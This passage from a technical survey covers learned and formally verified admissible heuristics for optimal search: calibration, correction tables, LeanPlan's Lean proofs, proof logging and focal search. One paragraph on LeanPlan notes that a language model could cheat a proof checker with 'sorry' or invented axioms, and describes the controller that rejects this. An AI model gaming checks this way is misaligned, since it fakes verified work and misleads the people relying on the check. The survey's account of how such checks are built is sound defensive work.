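| | Compressed table | 6.68 | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |
| 6 edges minus 4 edges (1.90, 21 MB) | CEA | 1.31 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 130 | 3.20 |
| | Cross-entropy | 1.89 | 0.15 | 6.4 million | 3.20 |
| | Compressed table | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 3.04 |

CEA lowered the overestimation rate by a factor of 700 to 50,000 compared with ordinary cross-entropy. It did best on the corners, where its average matched that of the original table. In search, the corner network generated fewer than half as many nodes as the compressed table. A 0.86 MB network did almost as well, but a 0.24 MB one overestimated about 88,000 entries. On the six edges, CEA gained only 0.24 moves over the compressed table and overestimated 3,800 entries.

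Futuhi and Sturtevant describe the corner heuristic as fully admissible, but an overestimation rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ over 88,179,840 entries is about 26 overestimates. Each entry covers roughly 490 billion positions of the full cube. Most of these positions are further from solved than the entry's table value, so an estimate slightly above that value is often still below the true distance. But for every entry, at least one position is exactly as far from solved as the table value. Running the shortest corner solution backwards from the solved cube reaches such a position. Each overestimated entry therefore makes the heuristic inadmissible for at least one position.

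### Checking and correcting every entry

A program that checks the network against every table entry to count the overestimates can also record them. Samadi and colleagues restored the full guarantee this way. After training, their program goes through the whole pattern database again and, wherever the network's value is too high, stores the entry and its correct value in a hash table. During the search, the program looks in the hash table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The resulting heuristic is admissible, so the usual optimality proof for A* applies and the guarantee is not probabilistic.

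The test used 100 random 15-puzzles. The original heuristic added the values of three tables, two covering six tiles each and one covering three. The networks replaced the two six-tile tables.

| Heuristic | Entries corrected | Memory (MB) | Nodes generated | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tables | none | 11.00 | 6.3 million | 2.39 |
| Tables compressed by half | none | 5.50 | 19.2 million | 7.92 |
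| Network | 8% | 1.30 | 11.7 million | 10.44 |
| Network and decision tree | 4% | 0.84 | 9.6 million | 5.42 |
| Network, decision tree and grouping | 2% | 0.50 | 7.3 million | 4.62 |

The decision tree identifies the entries, about 58% of the total, for which the sum of two smaller tables gives the exact value, and the network handles the rest. Grouping similar entries and training a separate tree and network for each group reduced the errors further.

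Most of the remaining memory holds corrections, so a lower overestimation rate saves space. The CEA loss is therefore useful even when a full guarantee is required. A correction to the seven-edge table needs 29 bits for the entry's number and 4 for its value, which fits in five bytes. The corrections would take about 51 kilobytes for the CEA network, plus the overhead of the hash table, and about 36 megabytes for the cross-entropy network, nearly ten times the size of that network.

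In *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues achieved full admissibility without a correction table. Their classifier also gives each possible value a probability. The program adds up the probabilities from the lowest value upwards and takes the value at which the total reaches a threshold q, rather than the most probable value. For every table entry, it computes the highest q that avoids an overestimate, then uses the lowest of these everywhere.

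One bad entry can therefore lower the estimates for many others. In the paper's example, one entry has a true value of 1, but the classifier puts 99% of the probability on 2 and only 1.63 × 10⁻¹⁸ on 1. Setting q to the smaller probability corrects that entry but lowers another entry's estimate from the correct 9 to 7.

Their other method trains a second network on the entries that the first overestimates, then uses the lower of the two estimates. Adding a network can never create new overestimates, because taking the minimum never raises a value. If each new network corrects at least one entry, the heuristic must eventually become admissible. Two networks were enough in their experiments, even for a table of more than 500 million entries.

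On the 15-puzzle, Li and colleagues trained one such pair for each of two tables and added the two estimates to a simple hand-written heuristic. With these four networks, the search needed 109,886 expansions on average, compared with 856,749 for compressed tables of similar size. Both searches took about three seconds, because evaluating the networks was slow even with a graphics processor and large batches. With the uncompressed tables, which use about 100 times as much memory, the search needed 12,325 expansions and took 0.03 seconds.

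All these methods require building the complete table first, so they save memory only during the search. The corrected heuristic never exceeds the table's values, but the check covers only the arithmetic used to run it. Futuhi and Sturtevant train in 32-bit precision and search in 16-bit, so checking the 32-bit network would not have been enough. For a network like DeepCubeA's, which takes the whole cube as input, there is no small table to check. Checking every position of the cube at a billion per second would take almost 1,400 years.

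### What a sample can promise

When a space is too large to enumerate, a program can only test a sample of it. Sakaue and Oki, and Futuhi and Sturtevant, give sample-complexity bounds on how many problems are enough for the average performance on the sample to be close to the expected performance on new problems from the same distribution.

The number of training problems needed depends on the pseudo-dimension, which measures how freely performance can vary with the choice of heuristic. It is the largest N for which we can choose N problems, and a threshold for each, so that every one of the 2^N possible patterns of results above and below the thresholds is produced by some heuristic. Greedy best-first search has at most n! different behaviours on n states, so 2^N ≤ n!, and N grows no faster than n log n.

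For A*, which also takes path costs into account, Sakaue and Oki prove a bound of order n² log n in general, and n log n when every action costs one. They also construct n − 4 problems for which every pattern occurs, so no analysis of this kind can prove a bound much below n without restricting the heuristics.

The required sample grows in proportion to the pseudo-dimension and to (H/ε)², where H is the range of the performance measure and ε is the accuracy wanted. Futuhi and Sturtevant show that for a heuristic learned from a pattern database with m entries, the pseudo-dimension term falls from n log n to m log n. For the corner table, m log n is still about four billion, before multiplying by (H/ε)² and any constants, so checking all 88 million entries takes less work and leaves no uncertainty.

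The bounds hold for all heuristics at once, so they apply no matter how the heuristic was trained. But an expected excess of 0.01 moves could mean that one problem in 200 has a solution two moves too long. The bound doesn't identify which problems these are or guarantee that the heuristic is admissible at any particular state.

The chance that a search meets an overestimate can be much higher than the overestimation rate, because a search doesn't visit states at random. Every solution to Rubik's Cube passes through a position one move from solved. Only 18 of the 88 million corner entries are at that distance, so a random sample would almost certainly miss them. A network that overestimated only those 18 would have a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷, lower than the rate Futuhi and Sturtevant measured, yet every solution would pass through an overestimated state.

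The heuristic also influences which states A* expands. A* expands states with low estimates early, while those with high estimates wait in the frontier, so checking only the expanded states will tend to find too few overestimates. The states in a search are also close together, which makes their errors related, so ten thousand states from one search can provide much less information about the heuristic's errors than one state from each of ten thousand problems.

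Whole problems can form an independent sample. Suppose a user draws N problems at random from those the system will face, and the search solves all of them optimally. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. After 1,000 successes and no failures, the user can therefore be 95% confident that the search fails on fewer than 0.3% of such problems. The user needs another solver to find the optimal costs and check the solutions against them.

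### Stopping rules and calibration

Li and colleagues write that a high probability of admissibility is not good enough for A*, though it could suit other algorithms. They cite, for example, the 2011 work of Roni Stern, Ariel Felner and Robert Holte on probably approximately correct search, which takes two numbers, ε and δ, and aims to return a solution costing at most (1 + ε) times the optimal cost C* with probability at least 1 − δ. If the best solution so far costs U, it meets this limit exactly when C* ≥ U/(1 + ε), so the search can stop once the probability that C* is below U/(1 + ε) is at most δ. With U = 22 and ε = 0.1, for instance, it can stop once the probability that some solution costs less than 20 is at most δ. The heuristic doesn't have to be admissible, but the search needs a reliable distribution for C*, which could come from solved problems whose start states had similar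 heuristic values.

Calibration lowers the heuristic's estimates and leaves A* unchanged. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) tests this on the 8-puzzle, the 2×2 Rubik's Cube and Lights Out, a puzzle where pressing a cell switches it and its neighbours on or off. Training lowers each target by 0.1 and multiplies squared overestimates by 100. After training, the program subtracts a fixed offset δ from every estimate. Sahay proves that the result is admissible if δ is at least the largest overestimate anywhere in the state space, so the guarantee depends on how the program measures δ.

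Sahay's program scrambles the solved puzzle with d random moves and takes the offset δ to be the largest value of h − d over 10,000 scrambles, or 0 if none is positive. Reversing the scramble solves the puzzle, so h* ≤ d, and h − d is at most the true overestimate, h − h*. The offset may therefore be too small, although Sahay concludes that it is conservative. Suppose a scramble of 9 moves leaves the cube 6 moves from solved and the network estimates 8. The true overestimate is 2, but h − d is −1, so the program records no overestimate.

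Such cases are common in long scrambles. The 2×2 cube has 18 possible turns, three for each face. If all are equally likely, each turn after the first has a one in six chance of using the same face as the turn before, and the two turns then merge into one or cancel out. About 81% of ten-turn scrambles contain at least one such pair and therefore leave the cube fewer than ten moves from solved.

On the 2×2 cube, Sahay reports 58.0% of problems solved and an average of 212.3 nodes both before and after calibration, as an offset of 0 would produce. The reported 100% admissibility on this puzzle is also measured against scramble depth, so it can miss the same overestimates. The evidence for Lights Out is much better. Sahay computed the true distance for all 512 states of the 3×3 version. Sahay's network overestimated none of them, even without the offset, while a network trained on mean squared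 error overestimated 69. The 2×2 cube has 3.7 million states by Sahay's count, few enough to compute all the true distances there too.

When true distances are known, an offset can have a precise statistical meaning. Sahay suggests conformal prediction, a general method for calibrating a model on held-out data, as future work. Suppose N calibration states and one new state are drawn independently from the same distribution. Each of the N + 1 states is equally likely to have the largest overestimate. If δ is the largest overestimate among the calibration states, the new state's overestimate therefore exceeds δ with probability at most 1/(N + 1), or about 0.01% for N = 10,000.

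This guarantee covers one random state, but A* needs the heuristic to be admissible along a whole optimal path. The same argument works for paths if the calibration uses problems instead of states. For each of N solved problems, the program records the largest overestimate along an optimal path, and δ is the largest of these records. For a new problem from the same distribution, the lowered heuristic is admissible along an optimal path with probability at least N/(N + 1). When it is, A* with reopening returns an optimal solution. The guarantee holds however the errors along a path depend on one another.

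The guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of problems changes. DeepCubeA's success on random 15-puzzles did not carry over to the hardest ones, and an offset calibrated on random puzzles could also fail there. A large offset also slows the search. Subtracting δ from every estimate except the goal's keeps the other states in the same order, apart from any estimates that would fall below 0, but A* can no longer stop until every other frontier state has an original score at least δ above the cost of the solution it has found. One badly overestimated calibration problem can therefore make every later search longer.

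## Heuristics that are admissible by construction or by proof

Asymmetric losses and calibration leave some chance of an overestimate, and correcting the remaining errors means visiting every entry of a table. A learned model can avoid both problems and keep full admissibility by choosing among heuristics that are all admissible, or by writing a heuristic with a proof that it is admissible. A planner can also prove, for each problem it solves, that its solution is optimal.

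Most of this work comes from classical planning, where a state is a set of facts and each action requires some facts, adds some and deletes others. A domain, such as lifts carrying passengers, describes the kinds of objects and actions. A task in that domain gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal.

### Learning which facts to keep

In planning, a pattern is a set of facts, and its pattern database stores the exact goal distances in a simplified task that ignores all other facts. As on the 15-puzzle, these distances never overestimate the real ones, because any plan for the real task also solves the simplified task at the same cost.

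The argument works for every pattern, so the choice of pattern can be learned without losing the optimality guarantee. A badly chosen pattern gives low estimates and slows the search, but it can't make A* return a suboptimal plan.

One pattern is rarely enough, because the table can double in size with each added fact. Planners therefore combine several small patterns, but adding their estimates can count the same action twice. Suppose a lift is at floor 1 and two passengers are waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3. The shortest plan has six actions: two moves, two boardings and two exits. A pattern that tracks the lift and one passenger gives an estimate of 4. Adding the estimates for the two passengers gives 8, because each estimate includes both moves.

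Cost partitioning avoids this by dividing each action's cost among the patterns, so that the shares add up to no more than the full cost. Let costᵢ(a) be pattern i's share of action a, and let hᵢ be the exact distance in pattern i under those shares. A cheapest real plan is also a plan in each simplified task, so hᵢ(s) is at most the sum of costᵢ(a) over its actions. Adding up the patterns gives

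Σᵢ hᵢ(s) ≤ Σₐ Σᵢ costᵢ(a) ≤ Σₐ cost(a) = h*(s)

where a runs over the actions of the plan. In the lift example, the first pattern can take the full cost of both moves and leave nothing for the second. The estimates are then 4 and 2, and their sum is exactly 6.

Saturated cost partitioning chooses the cost shares greedily. It computes the distances in the first pattern, then gives that pattern a share of each action's cost equal to the largest drop in distance the action can cause there. The old distances remain consistent under these shares, so the pattern's estimates don't change. The next pattern gets the remaining cost.

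Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, had a language model write Python programs that choose the patterns. Each program takes a task and returns a list of patterns, so one program serves a whole domain. The search for programs started from one that puts each goal fact in its own pattern. In each of 100 rounds, the evolutionary framework OpenEvolve prompted the model with some of the best programs so far to produce a new one, then scored it on up to 129 training tasks by how many states A* expanded and how long it took. A program could return at most 20 patterns of at most five million simplified states each, a limit that saved memory and was unrelated to admissibility.

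The best program for each of seven domains was tested on 30 new tasks, with three minutes per task. Two of the baselines enumerated patterns systematically, one using all informative patterns of up to three facts and the other keeping only those that improved the cost partitioning. Another baseline took the evolved patterns and replaced every non-goal fact with a random one.

| Domain | Up to three facts | Selected for cost partitioning | Evolved | Evolved, then randomised |
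|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 16 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Floortile | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Miconic | 20 | 19 | 4 | 3 |
| Rovers | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite | 16 | 15 | 16 | 5 |
| Transport | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 |
| Total solved | 75 | 74 | 61 | 41 |

The evolved programs matched or beat the best systematic baseline in five domains, but performed so poorly in Miconic, the lift domain, that they solved fewer tasks overall. Without Miconic, they solved 57 tasks and each systematic baseline solved 55. The randomised patterns solved 20 fewer tasks than the evolved ones, but they are also admissible, and the plans they found were still optimal.

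The evolved patterns helped mainly because they were quick to look up. On the 40 tasks that all the non-random methods solved, the evolved programs produced 1,230 patterns in total, compared with 49,157 for the three-fact baseline. The evolved patterns usually gave less accurate estimates, and A* expanded fewer states with them on only 15 of 55 tasks, but total search time was still shorter on 54 of 76 tasks.

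The same idea works for road maps. If a landmark is 10 km from one place and 25 km from another, then on two-way roads those places are at least 15 km apart, so a program can compute lower bounds from stored landmark distances. *AAC* (Le and Ngo, 2026) uses gradient descent to choose which landmarks to store. During training, the heuristic can be a weighted average of the bounds from different selections. An average of lower bounds is also a lower bound, so the heuristic is admissible at every training step, even if training goes badly.

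The trained selection needed between 1.9% and 22.7% fewer expansions than landmarks spread far apart in all 19 combinations of map and memory limit that Le and Ngo tested. A simple greedy selection also beat the spread-out landmarks in every combination, and the trained selection beat the greedy one in only four. The admissibility proof assumes exact distances, but Le and Ngo store them in 32-bit precision, so they subtract a small allowance for rounding. This subtraction can make the heuristic slightly inconsistent and force A* to reopen states.

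### Writing the heuristic and the proof together

In LeanPlan, by Pereira and colleagues, the heuristic can be any program that comes with a proof of admissibility. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, writes both in Lean, which is a programming language as well as a proof assistant. It has to prove two statements for each domain:

- h(s) = 0 for every reachable goal state s
- h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) for every action a that leads from a reachable state s to s′

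A heuristic that is goal-aware and consistent is admissible. To guarantee admissibility on reachable states, both properties need to hold only on those states, because every state on a plan from a reachable state is also reachable.

The heuristic for Miconic shows what such a proof involves. Let W be the set of passengers still waiting and R the set of those aboard, leaving out anyone whose trip is not part of the goal. F is the set of floors the lift still has to visit: the destinations of everyone in W or R and the floors where those in W are waiting, without the lift's current floor. The heuristic is

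h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|

A waiting passenger still has to board and leave, a passenger aboard only has to leave, and the lift needs at least one move for each floor in F. Every action costs one. With the lift at floor 1 and one passenger going from floor 2 to floor 3, the values are:

| Action | Lift at floor | Waiting | Aboard | Floors in F | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2, 3 | 4 |
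| Move to 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Board | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Move to 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | none | 1 |
| Leave | 3 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The proof has to cover every action, including bad ones. A move removes at most one floor from F, the one where the lift arrives, and may add back the floor it left. So h falls by at most one and can rise, which consistency allows. Boarding turns a 2 into a 1 and leaving turns a 1 into a 0. Both happen at the current floor, which F excludes, so F doesn't shrink. At a goal state all three sets are empty and h is 0.

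The heuristic can still underestimate. If one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3 and another from 3 to 2, a lift at floor 1 has to visit one of those floors twice. The shortest plan has seven actions, but h = 4 + 0 + 2 = 6.

In Lean, a proof is code whose type is the statement it proves. A small program called the kernel checks that the code has that type, and the check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts it took. The statement is about the same function that A* later runs, so there is no second copy of the heuristic that could differ from the proved one.

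Some of the facts a proof needs are not part of the domain description. For example, the Miconic proof assumes that each passenger has one destination. If a task listed both floor 3 and floor 4 as destinations for a passenger already aboard, the passenger could leave at either. With the lift at floor 3, one action would be enough, but a heuristic that counted floor 4 as a required stop would return 2. The language model therefore also writes a set of checks on the task's objects, start and goal. LeanPlan runs these checks before each search and uses the heuristic only if they all pass. The proof covers every task that passes, however large.

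The kernel alone can't stop a language model from cheating, because Lean lets an author leave a proof unfinished with the keyword `sorry` or declare the desired result as a new axiom. A separate controller rejects files that do this, rebuilds everything and confirms that the proofs use only Lean's standard axioms. It also runs the planner on the training tasks, because a heuristic that always returns 0 is easy to prove admissible but useless. LeanPlan has to solve at least as many of these tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner that uses saturated cost partitioning, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks both solve.

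Some heuristics depend on algorithms that nobody has proved correct. The heuristic for Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, uses distance tables that a breadth-first search computes in advance. LeanPlan checks that each finished table has the properties the proof needs, such as distances that fall by at most one per move, and replaces the table with zeros if it doesn't. The search itself therefore needs no proof, and any program could fill the tables, including a learned model.

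Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and three new ones that had not been public. Each domain had 90 test tasks, each with a 300-second limit.

| Domain | Scorpion | LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
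| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| **Competition domains** | **221** | **281** |
| Orrery (new) | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns (new) | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing (new) | 7 | 22 |
| **New domains** | **51** | **67** |

Much of the lead comes from Spanner, in which a worker walks along a one-way path, collecting spanners that each tighten a single nut. LeanPlan's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain ahead and discards the state. Without Spanner, LeanPlan still leads 209 to 191 in the competition domains. Scorpion solves more tasks in Miconic, Satellite, Sokoban, Transport and Cisterns. In Sokoban, Scorpion's abstractions probably capture some of the ways boxes block each other, which LeanPlan's heuristic does not account for.

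The language model took about 70 minutes per domain on average and cost $17.30. Pereira and colleagues ran it only once per domain, so the results don't show how much the heuristics vary between runs. Formally checked search took fairly little extra time. With no useful heuristic in either planner, LeanPlan took about 1.5 times as long to search as Scorpion and solved 162 tasks to Scorpion's 166.

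LeanPlan rejected three of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, because they failed the checks. Scorpion solved one of the three, which accounts for its lead in Cisterns. A user who wants an answer for a rejected task can run a planner with another admissible heuristic.

The proofs establish that a plan is optimal, but not that a task is unsolvable. LeanPlan's heuristics return natural numbers, which don't include infinity, so a value of 2⁴⁰ marks a state as a dead end. The proof shows only that such a state has no plan costing less than 2⁴⁰. If A* runs out of states, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan, not that none exists. LeanPlan also requires every action to have a cost of one.

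### A proof for each answer

A planner can also produce evidence that a particular plan is optimal. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) shows how A* can write out a proof that no plan costs less than some bound B. An ordinary plan validator then confirms that the plan A* found works and costs B, which together with the proof shows that the plan is optimal.

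The proof describes a set of pairs, each made up of a state and the cost spent to reach it. This set has to meet three conditions:

- It contains the start at cost 0.
- If it contains a state at cost c, and an action of cost k leads from there to another state, it contains that state at cost c + k, provided this is below B.
- It contains no goal state at a cost below B.

A plan cheaper than B would start inside the set and, by the second condition, stay inside it at every step. It would then reach a goal at a cost that the third condition rules out.

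The seven-state graph from the introduction to the guarantees has C* = 6. A* expanded S, B, A and C, selected the goal G at cost 6 and left D in the frontier. This set proves that 6 is optimal:

| State | Costs in the set | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0 or more | A* expanded S at g = 0 |
| A | 2 or more | A* expanded A at g = 2 |
| B | 2 or more | A* expanded B at g = 2 |
| C | 4 or more | A* expanded C at g = 4 |
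| G | 6 or more | A* selected G at g = 6 |
| D | 0 or more | 0 + h(D) = 6 |
| E | 1 or more | 1 + h(E) = 6 |

Every action leads from a pair in the set to another pair in the set. For example, going from B at cost 2 to C gives a cost of 5, which is at least 4. The search supplies the first five rows. A* never expanded D, only because the heuristic put the remaining cost at 6, so it never generated E and has no information about what lies beyond D. An independent checker cannot assume that this estimate is correct. The heuristic's code therefore has to supply a set that covers D and whatever can follow it, with a proof that the set meets the conditions.

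For a consistent, goal-aware heuristic, the set of all pairs with c + h(s) ≥ B will do. An action of cost k leads to a pair with

(c + k) + h(s′) ≥ c + h(s) ≥ B

and at a goal, where h is 0, the cost c is at least B. These are the same two properties that LeanPlan proves, but here they only have to hold for the task at hand.

Dold and colleagues write these sets and proofs as pseudo-Boolean constraints, linear inequalities over 0-1 variables. Each fact has its own variable, and other variables hold the binary digits of the cost. A general-purpose proof checker such as VeriPB can then check each step. B is unknown until A* finds a plan, so A* records the proof with placeholders and fills them in at the end.

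For a pattern database, one set covers every state that the search evaluates, and its proof goes through each simplified state and action once. Dold and colleagues calculate that logging the proof multiplies the running time by at most a constant factor, but they don't measure the factor. They leave cost partitioning to future work, so their method doesn't yet cover Phung and colleagues' heuristics or Scorpion's.

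*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) checks the theory in the proof assistant Isabelle. It proves that a valid certificate rules out plans with cost below the certified bound, and that a finished A* run with a suitable heuristic yields such a certificate. It also shows that the distances in a pattern database only have to be 0 at simplified goals and consistent along simplified actions, even if they aren't the true distances. A neural network could fill in the table, and the certificate would be valid as long as the values met these two conditions.

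### Can a neural network meet these conditions?

DeepCubeA's network returns an estimate without a justification. A program would need to prove that the network's estimates are consistent, or find some other set of pairs that justifies each estimate, to use such a network in a certified search.

A program can test a network for consistency by comparing its output at each state with its output at that state's successors. For the 2×2 cube, with 3.7 million states and 18 possible turns from each, this takes about 66 million comparisons. A network that passes and returns 0 at the goal is admissible at every state, so the test can prove admissibility without solving any cubes.

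A trained network could easily be inconsistent, though, because a single drop of more than one move between neighbours breaks consistency, even if both estimates are below the true cost. The calibration offset that Sahay subtracts doesn't help, because it leaves the difference between neighbours' estimates unchanged. Sahay found no reopenings in any test and suggests that the networks behave consistently in practice. This is weak evidence, since A* reopens a state only if an inconsistency makes it expand that state by a costlier route first.

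The full Rubik's Cube has too many states to enumerate. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints have a solution, can sometimes check all states at once. The constraints would describe the network's arithmetic and the effect of an action, and the solver would search for a state where h(s) > c(a) + h(s′). If it proved that no such state exists, the network would be consistent.

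Researchers have done this for similar conditions in program verification. *Neural Termination Analysis* (2021) trains networks to output a quantity that must fall as a program runs, which proves the program eventually stops. Like consistency, this is a condition on single steps, but it requires a minimum drop, whereas consistency sets a maximum. An SMT solver checks the networks, which are fairly small. According to the paper, standard solvers may not be able to handle larger ones.

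*Neural Model Checking* (2024) applies the idea to hardware designs, using tiny networks with low-precision arithmetic. Checking the networks took most of the computing time, but the method still scaled better than traditional symbolic model checking. DeepCubeA's network is far larger, so this result doesn't show that a solver could check one that size.

In continuous control, *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) alternates between training a value function and checking it with a solver. The solver searches for points where the function violates its defining equations by more than a set tolerance. Training continues on those points, and the loop ends when the solver proves that none remain. A similar loop could train a heuristic on its inconsistencies, but nothing guarantees that the loop would finish.

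An earlier robotics paper, *Design of Admissible Heuristics for Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2016), uses polynomials instead of networks. It searches for the best polynomial heuristic that satisfies a sufficient condition for admissibility. Polynomials of limited degree can express less than a large network, but the optimiser can enforce the condition while it searches.

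None of these four papers proves that a large neural network heuristic is admissible for a puzzle or a planning domain. Until someone does, it is more practical to have a model write ordinary code, as in LeanPlan, because a proof can follow the code's logic. The Miconic proof is short because each term in the formula counts something the actions must do, whereas a network's weights have no such meaning for a proof to use.

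### What a user still has to trust

A bug outside the proved part can still produce a wrong answer, so the guarantees differ in which programs have to be correct:

| Method | What the proof covers | What has to be correct besides |
|---|---|---|
| Learned patterns | The mathematics of patterns and cost partitioning | The code for the tables, the cost partitioning, the search and the parser |
| LeanPlan | The heuristic, the search and the plan's optimality in the grounded task | Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the parser, and the definition of the planning language in Lean |
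| Proof for each answer | The claim that no plan for this task costs less than B | The proof checker, the plan validator, and the code that reads the task and translates it into constraints |

The last column doesn't list the language model for any of them, and it doesn't list the planner when each answer comes with a proof. If a bug makes A* discard the optimal plan, the proof it writes should fail the check, and the user learns that something is wrong. With learned patterns, the user gets no such warning, because a faulty lookup table looks the same as a correct one.

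Behnke and colleagues have formally proved parts of the theory behind learned patterns. Their Lean library contains proofs that pattern databases are admissible and that combining admissible heuristics by cost partitioning gives an admissible heuristic, provided no action gets a negative share. The second theorem doesn't cover every case of saturated cost partitioning, which can assign negative shares. An AI system called Aristotle wrote these proofs on its own. It failed seven times on the proof for hmax, a standard planning heuristic that ignores what actions delete, and succeeded only after the researchers had broken the argument into steps.

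Their planner also runs, but only on very small tasks. It lists every combination of facts before searching, so each additional fact doubles the work. It took 11 seconds on a Miconic task with 12 facts and crashed on one with 18. The proofs don't cover the outside program it uses to read the task and list the possible actions. LeanPlan's results show that these limits come from the implementation and not from formal verification itself.

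Behnke and colleagues built their planner on the formal definitions used in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4* (Nicodemus, 2026).

All of these methods take the task description as given. LeanPlan's checks exposed an error in one of the competition's training tasks, in a domain where robots paint floor tiles. The start state listed a tile as clear even though a robot was standing on it, so a second robot could have moved onto it. A plan that used this move could have passed every proof check and been optimal for the task as written.

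## Learned guidance inside a cost bound

A learned model can guide a search without being admissible if a separate, admissible heuristic supplies the lower bound. The admissible heuristic determines which states are eligible, and the model chooses among them. Thayer and Ruml (2010) describe this as separating search guidance from the guarantee of solution quality, two roles that one heuristic usually fills. Nothing has to be proved about the model, and it doesn't have to be calibrated. Its output can be a cost, a ranking, or a probability from a policy.

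### Focal search

Judea Pearl and Jin Kim introduced the basic version, focal search, in 1982. The frontier is sorted by f = g + h, where h is admissible, and f_min is the lowest f in it. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It lists the eligible states, those in the frontier with f ≤ w · f_min. Many papers call this the FOCAL list.
2. It selects the eligible state that the model ranks highest.
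3. If that state is a goal, it returns the solution. Otherwise it expands the state, reopens any closed state to which it has found a cheaper path, and updates f_min.

If f_min is 10 and w = 1.5, the model may pick any state with f up to 15, but not one with f = 16, no matter how highly it ranks that state.

On the seven-state graph from the introduction, where C* = 6, suppose w = 1.4 and the model ranks G first, then C, B, D, E and A:

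| Frontier, with f | f_min | Limit | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| S 5 | 5 | 7 | S |
| B 5, A 6, D 7 | 5 | 7 | B |
| A 6, C 7, D 7, G 9 | 6 | 8.4 | C |
| A 6, D 7, G 7 | 6 | 8.4 | G |

The search returns a solution of cost 7 after three expansions, while A* needs four. In the third row the model ranks G highest, but G's f-value of 9 is above the limit.

The proof of the factor w uses the same fact as the optimality proof for A*. Until the search ends, the frontier contains a state n on an optimal path with an exact g, whatever the order of expansion. Since h is admissible, f(n) ≤ C*, and so f_min ≤ C*. When the search selects a goal, where h = 0, the cost C of the solution satisfies

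C = f(goal) ≤ w · f_min ≤ w · C*

Neither this argument nor completeness depends on the model. The limit never exceeds w · C*, so under the conditions that make A* stop, only finitely many states can ever become eligible. A model that always ranks the worst state highest can make the search try every other eligible state first, but the search will still find a solution.

The final value of f_min also gives a guarantee for the particular solution found. Since C* ≥ f_min, the solution costs at most C/f_min times the optimum, and this ratio is often lower than w. In the example it is 7/6, or about 1.17, while w is 1.4. If h is inconsistent, f_min can fall during the search, but every earlier value was also a lower bound on C*, so the program can keep the highest. A bug in the program could make the ratio wrong, but the proof logging described in the previous section could in principle let an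 independent program check that f_min is a lower bound.

### Multi-Heuristic A* and its anchor

Different heuristics can be useful in different parts of a space. *Improved Multi-Heuristic A\* for Searching with Uncalibrated Heuristics* (Narayanan, Aine and Likhachev, 2015) gives the example of a two-armed robot that must move to another room by the shortest route. If its arms are spread out, it gets stuck at the doorway. A heuristic that favours tucked-in arms would help there, and one that favours extended arms might help later, when the robot has to pick something up. Averaging the two would favour half-tucked arms, which are no use in either place.

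*Multi-Heuristic A\**, by Aine, Swaminathan and colleagues, handles this with several queues that share g-values. The anchor queue uses a consistent heuristic h₀ and sorts states by g + w₁ · h₀. Each of the other queues uses an arbitrary heuristic hᵢ and sorts by g + w₁ · hᵢ. The search takes turns among these other queues. On queue i's turn, it expands that queue's best state if the state's score is at most w₂ times the lowest score in the anchor queue. Otherwise, it expands the anchor's best state.

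The solution's cost is at most w₁ · w₂ times the optimal cost, C*. As in weighted A*, the lowest anchor score is at most w₁ · C*. If queue i selects a goal where hᵢ is 0, the goal's score equals the solution's cost. That score passed the test, so it is at most w₂ times the lowest anchor score, and therefore at most w₁ · w₂ · C*.

The test compares scores from different heuristics, so it works poorly if their scales differ. If the lowest anchor score is 10 and w₂ = 1.5, the threshold is 15. A network whose outputs are in the hundreds never scores below that, so the anchor makes every expansion and the network has no effect. A network whose outputs lie between 0 and 1 passes the test easily, but g then dominates its scores, and the expansion order is close to that of uniform-cost search.

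Narayanan and colleagues fix this by never adding a learned score to g. Their Focal-MHA* uses an ordinary A* search as the anchor and the same eligible states as focal search. In each round, it expands one eligible state for each heuristic, chosen by that heuristic's score alone, and then expands the anchor's state with the lowest f. The solution costs at most w · C*, and the search expands each state at most twice, once for the anchor and once for all the other heuristics together.

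### Learned policies and priorities

*Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search* (Araneda, Greco and Baier, 2021) replaces the model with a trained policy. Following even a good policy step by step works badly on long problems. If a policy picks an optimal action 95% of the time, the chance of 50 optimal choices in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

They tried several ways to turn the policy into a ranking. One multiplies the probabilities of the actions on the path to a state. Another counts discrepancies, which are the steps where the path departs from the policy's most probable action. Their derivation assumes each state has one optimal action. If the policy's accuracy is a and there are k other actions, a step that follows the policy is optimal with probability a, and a step that departs from it is optimal with probability (1 − a)/k. With a = 0.9 and k = 3, one departure lowers the probability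 that the whole path is optimal as much as 32 steps that follow the policy, so counting only the departures is a good approximation.

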